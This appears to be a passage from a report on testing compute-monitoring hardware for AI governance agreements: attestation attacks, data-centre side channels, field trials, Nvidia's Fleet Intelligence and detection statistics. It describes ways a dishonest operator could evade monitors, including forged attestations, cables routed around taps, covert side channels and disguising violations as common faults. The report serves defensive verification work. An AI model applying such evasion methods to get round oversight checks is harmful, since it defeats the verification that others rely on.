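The radio device shows why outside testers need to attack the sensors as well as the walls. Its designers assumed that an attacker couldn't predict how an intrusion would change the reflections. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) argues that a determined attacker might build or simulate a copy of the enclosure and practise on it. A test that doesn't give the attackers a copy wouldn't cover this kind of attack.

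### When attestation failed

Outside researchers have mounted serious physical attacks on confidential computing, a commercial technology that keeps data secret from a server's owner. It runs programs in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for use. It also signs an attestation for remote customers, much as the attestation modules proposed for compute monitoring would for a verifier.

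In 2025, researchers published several attacks that used physical access to a server. Red Hot Cyber's *With 50 dollars and physical access to the server* (2025) reports that a device costing less than $50 bypassed protections from Intel and AMD. Another attack, WireTap, targeted Intel's SGX. According to the security company Kaspersky, WireTap showed that an already known limitation could be exploited far more cheaply. A third attack, TEE.fail, affected newer Intel and AMD servers, and Nvidia GPUs whose attestation depends on those servers.

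The designers had assumed that attackers would mostly work through software, and that tampering with memory hardware would be expensive. This assumption proved wrong, so the signatures no longer provided the guarantee they were meant to. In some of the attacks, the researchers obtained a secret signing key from genuine hardware and could then sign false statements that looked valid. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) gives the blockchain services Secret Network and Crust as examples. Both used attestations to check that the people running their computers couldn't interfere with other users' data. After the attack, anyone could present a valid-looking attestation.

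Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim their products protect against this kind of physical attack. Nvidia said that physical security around the servers would reduce the risk. These answers may satisfy a customer who trusts the data centre's owner to keep intruders out, but they don't help a verifier, because the owner is the party it has to check.

Daniel Genkin, who worked on two of the attacks, pointed out in the same article that a cloud customer can't tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". A treaty inspector would at least know the address, and could put cameras and guards there. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and records of who enters, so that outside parties could check the building as well as the signature. Aarne adds that engineers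 still have to develop much of this, and that agreements will need precise standards.

Manufacturers have since extended encryption to more of the hardware. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. That should prevent some forms of eavesdropping, but researchers broke the servers tested in 2025 even though their memory was encrypted. Before relying on the new system, a verifier would want outsiders to attack it with full physical access and publish the results. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists tamper protection against attackers up to and including states as an open problem.

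### Blocking side channels

A prover may not have to open any device if information can bypass it through a side channel, an unintended path out of a machine such as radio emission, sound or small changes in power use. Even a perfect network tap would miss anything that hidden work communicated this way.

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit AI research organisation, surveyed these channels and possible defences over three weeks. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) assumes that the prover will exploit any gap, but only if it is unlikely to be caught. The verifier would need only one detection, whereas in ordinary computer security the attacker needs only one successful break-in.

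MIRI also doesn't try to block everything. It would tolerate a few kilobits a second, which is too little for most hidden AI work. At 5 kilobits a second, moving a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take more than three years. Without defences, the channels could carry far more:

| Channel | Data rate |
|---|---|
| Radio emission from ordinary memory chips | 300 kb/s at close range, 100 kb/s through 15 cm of concrete |
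| Ultrasound through air | 800 kb/s over 0.7 m, 180 kb/s over 6 m |
| Ultrasound through solid metal | 17 Mb/s through 63.5 mm of steel |
| Ultrasound through pipes and cooling water | 4 Mb/s across layers of steel and water |
| Vibrations picked up by optical fibre | Megabits a second (estimate) |
| Power cables | 1 kb/s using software alone, megabits a second with added hardware (estimate) |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kb/s (estimate) |
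| Magnetic fields through a metal cage | 40 b/s over 1.5 m |

Most of these rates come from laboratory experiments with purpose-built equipment, which a prover would have to hide from inspectors. The radio channel and the slower power-cable channel need only the computer's normal parts, so MIRI would deal with radio and power cables first if time were short.

The most that a channel can carry is

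$$C=B\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right),$$

where $B$ is the range of frequencies available, $S$ is the power of the signal and $N$ is the power of the noise. The verifier can reduce $S$ with metal walls and filters, and increase $N$ by transmitting random noise. To limit a channel one gigahertz wide to one kilobit a second, the signal must be weaker than a millionth of the noise, or about 62 dB below it.

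MIRI's example puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with metal between the racks and a noise transmitter inside. The verifier knows what noise it is sending, so its receiver can subtract that noise and check for other signals. Experimenters have removed 39 dB of known noise this way using ordinary radio equipment. Gaps between racks would interrupt vibrations, and letting the cooling water fall through air would break the path through the pipes. Inspectors would look for hidden transmitters.

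Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 dB between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz. They follow an American government specification that the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also requires for racks handling the models it protects. AI racks are harder to shield this well because they need large openings for air, power and cables. MIRI therefore relies on several weaker barriers, and nobody has measured their combined effect.

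Power cables leave the smallest margin. Commercial filters block high frequencies but let through a band of several kilohertz. MIRI estimates that each cable could still carry 10 to 67 kilobits a second, or 640 kilobits to 4.3 megabits a second across the 64 cables of one eight-rack group. MIRI expects added noise to reduce this to tens of bits a second per cable. At 50 bits a second each, the 64 cables would together carry 3.2 kilobits a second, most of what MIRI is willing to tolerate.

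The limit also has to apply to the whole site, because testing one enclosure wouldn't establish how much the site leaks. A site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 350 groups of eight 72-GPU racks. If each group leaked 5 kilobits a second and all of it escaped the building, the total would be about 1.7 megabits a second, enough to move the 70-billion-parameter model out in less than four days. Limiting this leakage would achieve little if the monitored traffic remained a better way to get data out. Cankaya and colleagues estimated that hidden choices in the AI's answers could carry 40 megabits a second in the worst case.

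MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group of racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price, not counting guards and inspections. Dismantling ten racks at $4 million each could destroy $40 million of hardware, and if 1% of racks were altered, there would be only a 10% chance that the ten included one. MIRI thinks such teardowns would strongly deter tampering, but describes this as intuition and is unsure whether inspectors or attackers would have the advantage.

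Nobody has built the complete defence, and MIRI expects the parties to an agreement to want a red team to test a prototype before they trust it. An inspector could first put a transmitter of known strength inside the enclosure, measure how much of the signal gets out, and repeat the test whenever someone has opened the door. The red team could then bring its own transmitters and try to send a known file past the sensors within an agreed time. Testers would record how much of the file arrived and whether the sensors raised an alarm.

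The parties would also have to decide what to tell the red team. MIRI suggests keeping the full sensitivity of the sensors secret, so that a prover can never be sure it will escape detection. Johnston advised assuming that the attacker knows the equipment, and a prover that insists on inspecting every device for espionage will learn a lot about it anyway. Giving the red team the full specifications would show how well the defence works once the prover knows them too.

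## What do field trials add?

A field trial puts the equipment into a working data centre before anyone relies on what it reports. Unlike a laboratory, the data centre has customers, its own staff and jobs, and repair crews who have to work around the equipment at night.

### What only a working site reveals

Real workloads vary more than any set of recordings. Nvidia, describing its GPU monitoring service Fleet Intelligence, treats mixed hardware, fast-changing software, tight power limits and uneven loads from many customers as normal for a large fleet. A classifier calibrated in January may therefore have to handle an inference package it wasn't calibrated on in March, or a job missing from the permitted list. A trial lasting several months shows how often this happens, and so how often the verifier would have to recalibrate.

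Heat affects both the monitor and the hardware it measures. A sensor that was accurate in a cool laboratory may drift in the hot air behind a rack. GPUs slow down when they overheat, which makes their power pattern differ from the one a classifier has learned. A bulky monitor can make this worse by blocking airflow.

Repairs can look like tampering because a replacement GPU has a different key and a firmware update changes the values that attestation compares. If technicians replace a card every week, the verifier needs a way to confirm each replacement quickly without giving the prover an excuse to swap in altered hardware.

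Staff also find ways around equipment that slows them down. Suppose a link fails at 3 a.m. and the approved repair requires a call to the verifier. A technician can instead restore service in two minutes by running a spare cable around the tap, but the tap then records nothing. Testers should ask staff to report such workarounds without penalty, then repeat the marked-packet test to find any that nobody reported. If there are many, the approved procedure is probably too slow.

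The monitor may also slow down the customers' work. To measure this, testers can put it on one of two similar servers for a month, then move it to the other. Let $s$ be the percentage by which server A naturally outperforms server B, and $m$ the slowdown that the monitor causes. A's lead over B in the two months is

$$D_1=s-m,\qquad D_2=s+m,$$

so $m=(D_2-D_1)/2$. If A completes 1% less work than B while it has the monitor and 3% more afterwards, the monitor costs 2%. The calculation assumes that both servers receive similar jobs throughout.

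### How to run a trial

Suppose the prover claims that a cluster ran only inference. A trial of the monitoring could have these stages, with illustrative lengths:

| Stage | Length | What the testers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 weeks | Record the site's output, faults and repairs before connecting the monitor | What is normal for the site |
| Shadow operation | 12 weeks | Let the monitor raise alarms that have no consequences for the operator | False alarms, lost data and slowdown |
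| Planted violations | 8 weeks | Arrange hidden training at times unknown to the people who handle alarms | Miss rate and time to detection |
| Live alarms | 4 weeks | Pause the affected jobs after each alarm, as an agreement might require | Disruption, and workarounds by staff |
| Attack | 8 weeks | Try to hide training or alter the monitor, using the operator's access | How much effort cheating takes |

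If engineers calibrate the monitor on recordings from the baseline period, the testers have to control what runs during those recordings. In Kimpson's simulation, 90 seconds of secret training was enough to ruin the threshold.

During shadow operation, the testers use the site's job records to trace every alarm to its cause. A period without alarms provides no evidence about missed violations and only limited evidence about false alarms. If a monitor raises no false alarms in a time $T$, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/T$ at 95% confidence. Twelve weeks on two servers is 168 server-days, so the rate could still be as high as one false alarm per server every 56 days. At that rate, a site with 12,500 such servers, or 100,000 GPUs, would have more than 220 false alarms a day.

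Before planting violations, the testers should add a long random number to their schedule and publish a hash of the result, so that nobody can guess the contents. When they reveal the schedule afterwards, everyone can check that they haven't dropped a violation that the monitor missed. If the monitor detects 59 out of 59 planted violations, the testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of violations of that kind. They should also plant ordinary mistakes, such as a cable that bypasses a tap.

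The live stage is necessary because people may ignore alarms that have no consequences. They are more likely to look for workarounds once an alarm stops their jobs.

The parties also need to publish their pass criteria before the trial starts, so that they can't choose thresholds to suit the results. They might require a miss rate below 5% for each kind of hidden training, at most one false alarm a month, and a slowdown below 1%. If engineers modify the monitor during the trial, the count of clean detections has to start again.

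A builder who sees the test plan can tune the monitor to it, even unintentionally, and a tester who hopes for another contract from the builder has a reason to attack gently. To reduce both problems, the parties can have the builder repair the equipment, outside testers choose the attacks, and a separate group score the results. The testers should receive the same fee whatever they find, and have the right to publish their findings after a fixed delay for repairs. The operator needs to be able to stop a test that endangers customers' work, but the published results should list every test it stopped.

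### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* (2026) describes a planned trial with some of these features. It is the developer's own account and contains no results. The company, a start-up that develops verification tools, plans to fit monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100 GPUs each. The servers belong to a government-funded research institute and will keep running its normal workloads. The project is due to last 18 months.

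The equipment should let an outsider check three claims. The attacks in the last column come from Lucid's list of what the red team will target:

| Claim | Evidence | Relevant attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Where the computing runs | An identity fixed in added hardware, which auditors compare with the server's physical location | Replacing the memory chip that holds the firmware, or entering through a debug port |
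| How the operator uses the servers | A signed list of declared jobs, compared with power and network measurements | Falsifying power readings, or routing traffic through hidden channels |
| What model the servers have loaded | Attestation by the protected areas of the CPU and GPU | Forging an attestation |

An added FPGA-based control module starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware of the other components and signs the power readings. A programmable network card and a second device limit and measure the traffic. Another computer inside the cluster, the "Assurance Node", compares this evidence with the job list and issues a receipt. Each receipt includes a hash of the one before, so removing one later would break the chain.

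Lucid's equipment keeps measurements of the traffic but no copy of its contents, which leaves less confidential data to protect than a full recording would. But with the measurements alone, a verifier couldn't rerun a job and check its answers the way a verifier would in Cankaya's design. Lucid also plans to develop trial versions of recomputation for the red team to attack.

The institute decides how to attack the system, and Lucid doesn't review the test plan beforehand, so it can't prepare for particular attacks. Lucid repairs what the institute breaks. Before testing begins, both agree on a publication procedure that covers failures as well as successes. The institute also runs the cluster, so its testers start with much of the access that a dishonest prover would have. But it has agreed to host the project and may want it to succeed. Publishing the full test plan afterwards would let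 outsiders judge whether the attacks were serious.

Lucid lists four targets:

- an error of at most 10% when estimating computing from power, compared with H100 benchmarks
- detection of an unauthorised change in the GPUs' location
- detection of network traffic above approved limits
- repair of every vulnerability found during testing that the standard severity scale rates "high" or "critical".

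The power target is loose for a system this small. One GPU is 6.25% of the 16, so if the estimate for the whole system were 10% too low, one GPU could train all the time undetected. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, a shared bias of 10% would correspond to 10,000 GPUs. The trial therefore needs to measure how much of the error is common to all servers.

The two detection targets have no miss rate, false-alarm rate or time limit. A system that detected one relocated GPU in one test would meet the second target as worded, even if it would miss most relocations. The repair target depends on the red team's skill, since a team that found nothing would leave nothing to repair. Johnston's clients often had no evidence that their repairs to seals worked, so the institute should attack each repaired part again.

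The claim about the loaded model depends on attestation, which the TEE.fail attack has already undermined for Nvidia GPUs. Lucid says its overlapping layers do not depend on any single source of trust. The institute's testers will have the physical access that the attack requires, and repeating it would be a good early test of whether Lucid's other evidence exposes a forged attestation.

Even 18 months without a breakdown would provide little evidence of reliability. Two control modules running all that time would accumulate 26,280 device-hours, which is only enough to show with 95% confidence that the mean time between failures exceeds one year. The actual running time will be shorter because Lucid has to build the modules first.

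Lucid says that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices in the data path and proving that each is correctly installed. It also says that the system can't detect computing on undeclared machines, and that side channels will be measured and limited but some will remain. It concludes that the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack".

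The project is expected to produce a working 16-GPU demonstrator, prototypes of the added hardware, published formats for the job lists and receipts, and a record of the attacks. Other developers could reuse the formats and attack methods even if this system failed.

### Amodo's status report

Amodo, which tested the memory wipes, tracks the wider field in a status report, the *Verification SITREP*. The report grades 17 pieces of engineering work that a system of network taps and recomputation would need. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for such a system, gives the totals as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, so either a total is wrong or one piece of work appears in two groups.

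Lucid's post and the *Fides* description also give some of the individual grades:

| Work | Grade |
|---|---|
| Security of the servers that rerun declared work | Not on track |
| Reporting of verification results | Not on track |
| Proof that taps are correctly installed | Not on track |
| Physical security and audits | Not on track |
| Red-team attacks on recomputation | Not started |
| Memory wipes | Uncertain |

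Lucid says the underlying algorithms are much further along than the work needed to turn them into an installed system. Lucid has an interest in stressing this gap, because its testbed is meant to close part of it. But several of the lagging items do need a real building. According to the *Fides* description, software alone could make some progress on 11 pieces of work, which leaves six that need hardware or a site.

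Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes the company's own pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' method for comparing tokens, on a rack of H200 GPUs. The combination matters because a packet the tap loses could make an honest answer fail the comparison. Amodo also writes that Lucid is "currently operating" its testbed, but the post presents both companies' projects as shared work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

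Other groups were still planning their demonstrations when about 40 people met in Berkeley for a workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that the participants wanted to build small systems from parts already on sale, but that the field lacked engineers and money. They also discussed the trade-off between programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, and FPGAs, which offer better security. A trial with the cards could show how a tap handles real traffic, but someone would have to repeat the security tests on the FPGA version.

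Cankaya thinks his complete system is not ready even for attacks in the laboratory, and he has asked readers to look for weaknesses in the design on paper first. This order is sensible because fixing a design on paper costs far less than replacing installed equipment.

### Two nuclear programmes

Nuclear inspectors have had decades to learn how to move equipment from the laboratory to the field. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions and let inspectors search suspected test sites, but it has never entered into force, so nobody has carried out a real search under it. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for these searches, practises with large exercises instead.

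In November and December 2014, the CTBTO held a five-week exercise near the Dead Sea in Jordan. More than 200 people took part, with about 150 tonnes of equipment. The inspectors searched nearly 1,000 square kilometres of a fictional state called Maridia, which another fictional state suspected of a secret nuclear test. They used 15 of the 17 techniques that the treaty permits, including flights over the area, sensors for small earthquakes and measurements of radioactive gases. The organisers had to simulate the evidence of a test because they could not set off a real nuclear explosion.

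The exercise tested how the techniques and people worked together. Inspectors had to move equipment through a hot, remote area, decide where to search next and negotiate with their hosts over access. The UK–Norway exercises rehearsed similar negotiations on a much smaller scale. Disputes over access also arise in data centres, where the operator may refuse to open a room that holds customers' data.

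Five weeks of work by more than 200 people produced only one complete inspection of one scenario, so an exercise like this can't establish how often a gas detector misses a real leak. Developers of AI verification hardware could measure miss rates cheaply by planting many violations on a few servers, and reserve a full mock inspection for testing the procedures.

The CTBTO also treated the exercises as a series. After the first large one, in Kazakhstan in 2008, it turned the lessons into a multi-year programme of work, then tested the changes in three smaller exercises before going to Jordan. A single trial that ends with a list of faults would leave out the work of fixing them and testing the fixes.

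The International Atomic Energy Agency has a different task, because its inspectors use the same kinds of instrument repeatedly in many countries. It therefore treats testing an instrument and authorising its use as separate steps. A new instrument must meet the agency's requirements and withstand conditions such as heat, humidity and radiation. Specialists look for ways to tamper with it, and inspectors try it at working nuclear sites. The agency then decides whether to authorise it for routine inspections.

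One example is an instrument that uses gamma radiation to image the rods inside a bundle of spent nuclear fuel, which can reveal whether any have been removed. The agency authorised it in 2017 after developers tested it on real fuel. The testers already knew where the rods were in the test bundles, so they could check the images against the true positions, which they couldn't do in an ordinary inspection.

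*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the IAEA's methods one by one as possible models for AI. Equipment authorisation would be harder to copy than the tests. States have given the IAEA a mandate to inspect, so it has a reason to decide which instruments its inspectors may carry. No AI agreement has yet given anyone a comparable role, so the institute testing Lucid's equipment can publish a result but can't authorise the equipment for use elsewhere.

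### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has already reached far more chips than any of the AI verification pilots. Before its release, Nvidia described it as an optional service that would help data centres avoid breakdowns. Nvidia also said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

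By then, the US government was trying to stop people from smuggling advanced chips to China. In early November, Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol their chips to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a wider requirement for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that customers could use it to verify the identity and location of their products during audits by US export-control officials.

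The service depends on a program that the customer installs on each server. The program sends readings such as power, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud. It can't change the server's settings, and anyone can inspect its source code. For the integrity check, the GPU measures its own configuration and signs the result. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on request, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, gets only the health monitoring.

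A pass shows that a GPU is genuine and has approved firmware, but not what the GPU computed or for whom. TecnoAndroid points out that a company can rent chips abroad without importing any, which even a perfect location check wouldn't prevent.

There is less public information about the location check. TRT World reported before the release that the software would estimate a chip's position from communication delays to servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's technical description of the finished service doesn't explain how it determines location. If it uses delays, a reply that arrives after a time $t$ limits the chip's distance to

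$$d_{\max}=\frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. That is 150 km for each millisecond. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server in Hanoi could rule out a chip in China only if the reply arrived within about one millisecond. The time that the GPU needs to sign the reply counts against this limit too. A slow reply proves nothing either way, because it could come from a distant chip or a nearby one on a busy network.

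Testers could enrol chips at known addresses, record the round-trip delays for several weeks at busy and quiet times, and count how many chips the location service places in the wrong country. A spool holding 100 km of optical fibre adds about a millisecond to the round trip, so it can imitate a move across a border. Testers should also try to answer the service's checks from a different machine with a copied key.

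Neither Nvidia's announcement nor its technical description cites an independent test of the service or gives an error rate for the locations it reports. Nvidia developed the service with feedback from early customers, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. Lambda's chief scientist praised its alerts for catching failures and early warning signs. This is useful evidence about maintenance, but those customers wanted to keep their GPUs running, and nobody reports that they tried to deceive the service.

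The number of enrolled GPUs doesn't measure the service's success against smuggling either, as TecnoAndroid points out. Someone planning to smuggle a chip would avoid enrolling it or would disconnect the server before moving it. The service can help with such chips only if somebody compares enrolled chips with sales records and investigates any that are missing or have stopped reporting. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose.

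The customer also controls much of the evidence. According to Infobae, the service doesn't by default require customers to share locations with Nvidia or the US government, and a spokesperson said regulators wanting data would contact users directly. This protects customers' privacy, but an auditor who receives a report from the customer needs a way to check that nobody has edited it. Nvidia's description says the GPU signs its measurements, but mentions no signature on the reports customers download.

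Operators can still use a large fleet to measure errors that are too rare to measure on a small testbed. Suppose an integrity check wrongly fails one healthy GPU in 10,000. With daily checks, 100,000 GPUs would produce ten false alarms a day, while Lucid's 16 would produce about one in the entire 18 months. Nvidia could publish the false-alarm rate for the chips that support the check, and how often servers stop reporting and why.

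Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers after delivery to verify that its products are still where they are allowed to be. Those visits could also test its Fleet Intelligence software, if the visitors count the chips and record their serial numbers before seeing what the software reports.

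## How much evidence is enough to accept a device, and to keep trusting it?

Nvidia's visitors could count how many chips the software locates incorrectly, but someone would still have to decide how many such errors to accept. That depends on what a prover could do with them. A monitor that overlooks ten GPUs in 100,000 may be good enough to prevent large training runs but useless for preventing model theft.

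### Starting from the violation

Nuclear inspectors start from what a state would need to make a weapon. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming it has already built and tested the facilities. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel.

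The quantity determines how small a loss the inspectors must be able to detect, and the time determines how often they must check. The IAEA also sets a required probability of detection. It plans for a state that takes a significant quantity all at once and for one that takes it a little at a time.

Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity of computing. Cankaya asks how much hidden work would matter, and whether a prover would need several secret training runs to defeat an agreement to slow AI development, but leaves both questions open. As an illustration, suppose the parties decide that a hidden run of $10^{25}$ operations matters. If a GPU performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the run takes about 290,000 GPU-days. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, the prover could do it quickly or slowly:

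| | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 10,000 | 800 |
| Duration | 29 days | About a year |
| Share of the site's computing | 10% | 0.8% |

Suppose the parties also want a 95% chance of detecting the run before it is half finished. These choices set a deadline and a tolerable miss rate (5%) for the whole monitoring system, and the verifier can use both to calculate how much checking it needs.

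### How many records to check

If a fraction $p$ of records is false, the chance that $k$ random challenges all land on true records is $(1-p)^k$, so the probability of detecting at least one false record is $1-(1-p)^k$. With 3,200 challenges and one false record in a thousand, the chance of missing every false record is $0.999^{3200}$, or about 4.1%. The probability of detection is then 95.9%, which matches the 96% that Cankaya and colleagues give.

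The formula holds only if the prover can't predict which records will be checked and every check of a false record exposes it. If checks expose only half of the false records they examine, $p$ in the formula becomes $p/2$. The same 3,200 challenges then have only an 80% chance of exposing a false record, and the verifier needs about 6,400 to get back to 96%.

For the hidden training run, suppose the prover submits one record for each hour of each GPU, and hidden work makes that hour's record false. To reach 95%, the verifier needs 29 challenges in the first two weeks of the fast run, or 373 in the first six months of the slow one. Both come to about two a day. This is no coincidence, because 95% detection takes roughly $3/p$ challenges, and a run that uses a smaller share of the site lasts proportionately longer. The daily number is about

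$$r=\frac{3N}{W},$$

where $N$ is the number of GPUs at the site and $W$ is the number of GPU-days the prover can use before the deadline.

For a given fraction of false records, the number of challenges needed doesn't depend on the total number of records. But a violation of fixed size makes up a smaller fraction of the records at a larger site, so detecting it takes more challenges. At a site with a million GPUs, the verifier would need about 20 challenges a day to detect the same run.

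The parties can set the false-alarm limit in a similar way, starting from how many alarms they can investigate. If each recomputation had a 1% false-alarm rate, two challenges a day would produce a false alarm about every seven weeks, which a small team could easily handle.

### When the risk of being caught deters cheating

A 95% chance of detection may be more than the verifier needs. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied parties who want to compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that everyone follows the rules or that a cheater will do anything. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, who will cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this described many companies and governments.

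Protection against cheating can be measured by a deterrence factor $\varepsilon$, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. In one protocol that uses this measure, one party prepares several copies of a scrambled circuit, and the other picks one at random to use and opens the rest to check them. If one copy in ten is bad, it escapes detection one time in ten. The same is true of one altered device among ten when the parties draw lots to choose which one to keep and dismantle the rest. Together with a similar safeguard elsewhere in the protocol, three copies give $\varepsilon=0.5$ and ten give about 0.9. Accepting a lower deterrence factor makes the protocol much more efficient.

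Cankaya applies this idea to AI agreements. If $q$ is the chance of being caught, $C$ the cost of being caught and $G$ the gain from cheating, a prover who weighs the two has no reason to cheat when

$$qC>G.$$

This version assumes the prover keeps the gain even when caught, as it would if it had already copied a stolen model. If detection stops a training run before it produces anything useful, the prover gains only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes $qC>(1-q)G$. Suppose the penalty for being caught is half the gain from cheating. Then any $q$ above 67% deters a prover who would lose the gain when caught, but even certain detection does not deter one who would keep it. Detecting cheating early can therefore deter it more than slightly reducing the miss rate.

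Aumann and Lindell prove that $\varepsilon$ holds for their cryptographic protocols against every adversary with realistic computing power, under standard assumptions about encryption. But for a network tap or power meter, $q$ is an estimate based on the attacks that somebody tried.

A prover can also secretly try its attacks on a replica, as Cankaya acknowledges, and use only those that work reliably. Suppose a red team tests 20 attacks, and the monitor always catches 19 of them and never catches the other. The average detection rate is 95%, but a prover who has rehearsed all 20 can use the one that is never caught. Checking every week wouldn't help, because that attack would work every time. Repeated checks would help if each had an independent chance of detecting the attack. With a 5% chance each week, the verifier would catch 93% of provers who cheated for a year.

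The parties should therefore judge a monitor by its worst result against any attack, and expect later attacks to produce worse results. Cankaya replies that an attacker would have to get past every layer of the system at once, using a weakness that open red-teaming had missed. Choosing records at random also helps, because an attacker can use a replica to learn how a device responds, but not which records the verifier will ask for. The verifier can also recheck old records if better methods become available in a few years, so the prover has to believe that its forgery will survive methods it can't yet test against.

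Deterrence also fails if the prover can explain the evidence away. Aumann and Lindell require that their protocols practically never accuse an honest party, because otherwise a cheater could blame the accusation on an anomaly in the protocol. No monitoring hardware meets that standard. If other governments accept a detected violation as real only with probability $a$, the condition for deterrence becomes $qaC>G$. With a 90% chance of detection and a penalty four times the gain, the expected penalty is 3.6 times the gain if governments always accept the evidence. If they accept it only one time in five, the expected penalty falls to 0.72 times the gain, which is too little to deter cheating.

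### False alarms in a large fleet

Even a very low error rate per check can produce many false alarms when there are many checks. If a verifier has 10,000 devices and each performs one check a minute, they perform 14.4 million checks a day. At one false alarm per million checks, that produces about 14 false alarms a day, or more than 5,000 a year.

If 100 devices ran for three weeks without a false alarm, that would establish with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than one in a million. Limiting the whole fleet to one false alarm a month would require a rate below one in 432 million, which would take 100 devices about 25 years to demonstrate. The full fleet could demonstrate it in 90 days, so the parties might have to install every device and run them all, with no consequences for alarms, before they know whether the false alarms are manageable.

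Requiring two kinds of device to agree can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose each of 10,000 machines has a power meter and a network tap, each with the same false-alarm rate as before. If their errors are independent, both devices on a machine will raise a false alarm in the same hour about once every three years across all 10,000 machines. However, a power cut could trigger both at once, and the system would miss any violation that only one of them can detect.

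A prover could also hide violations among the ordinary alarms. One extra alarm a day would go unnoticed, since the daily number would typically vary by about four. Over 100 days, the verifier would expect 1,440 alarms, give or take 38, so another 100 would stand out. The verifier can detect this excess only if it already knows the normal rate, which is one reason to record every fault during the trials.

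### Deciding whether an alarm means cheating

A hash mismatch could result from cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a bug in the evaluation software. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against escalating on such ambiguous evidence. He proposes an investigation procedure in which the prover discloses progressively more until the parties can attribute the alarm to error or malice, but he doesn't specify the steps.

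A catalogue of the ordinary faults seen in trials would make the early steps much faster. It should record what each fault looks like, how often it occurs, what else happens at the same time and what makes it stop. If the trials show that nearly all hash mismatches occur when the recorder is overloaded, a mismatch on a quiet link deserves more attention. If the prover blames a faulty transceiver, the parties can replace it and see whether the mismatches stop.

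The following procedure is an illustration, with the assumption that each step explains 90% of the alarms that reach it:

| Step | What the prover has to disclose | Alarms a year reaching this step |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check automatically | Nothing new | 5,256 |
| Compare the alarm with the fault catalogue and other devices | Fault and maintenance logs | 526 |
| Recheck the original data in the secured facility | The result of the check | 53 |
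| Inspect the site together and send the device to a laboratory | Access to the building and the device | 5 |

About one alarm every two years would remain unexplained. The parties should decide in advance how to respond, because the evidence may not settle every case, although Cankaya hopes it will. One unexplained alarm might lead only to extra checks. Three in a month would be much more suspicious, since if faults were independent, an honest prover would have about a 1 in 75,000 chance of that many. The investigators would still have to rule out a common cause, such as a bad batch of parts.

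Either party might exploit the procedure to cheat. A prover who knows the catalogue can disguise a violation as the most common fault, and a verifier could set off alarms to gain access to the building. Recording how often each fault occurs would make the prover's disguise easier to detect, and limiting joint inspections would reduce the verifier's opportunities. The wider difficulty, according to an article in the national security publication War on the Rocks, is that additional assurance tends to expose more strategically valuable information. The article proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

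Aumann and Lindell faced a smaller version of the problem, because a party's computer might crash mid-protocol. They argue that an honest party can save each message to disk and resume, so an unrecoverable crash at the critical moment would be highly suspicious. Designers of a compute monitor could apply the same principle by requiring the prover to store its own copy of the traffic and building the tap to keep recent hashes through a power cut. An ordinary fault should then rarely leave a gap that nobody can fill.

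Evidence also has to convince people outside the dispute. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the covert-adversary model so that an honest party who detects cheating receives a certificate it can publish. The certificate reveals nothing about the honest party's data, and a malicious party can't forge one to frame an innocent party. A signed record from a monitor could serve part of this purpose if investigators could show that the device was sound and its key was secure.

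### Keeping trust after acceptance

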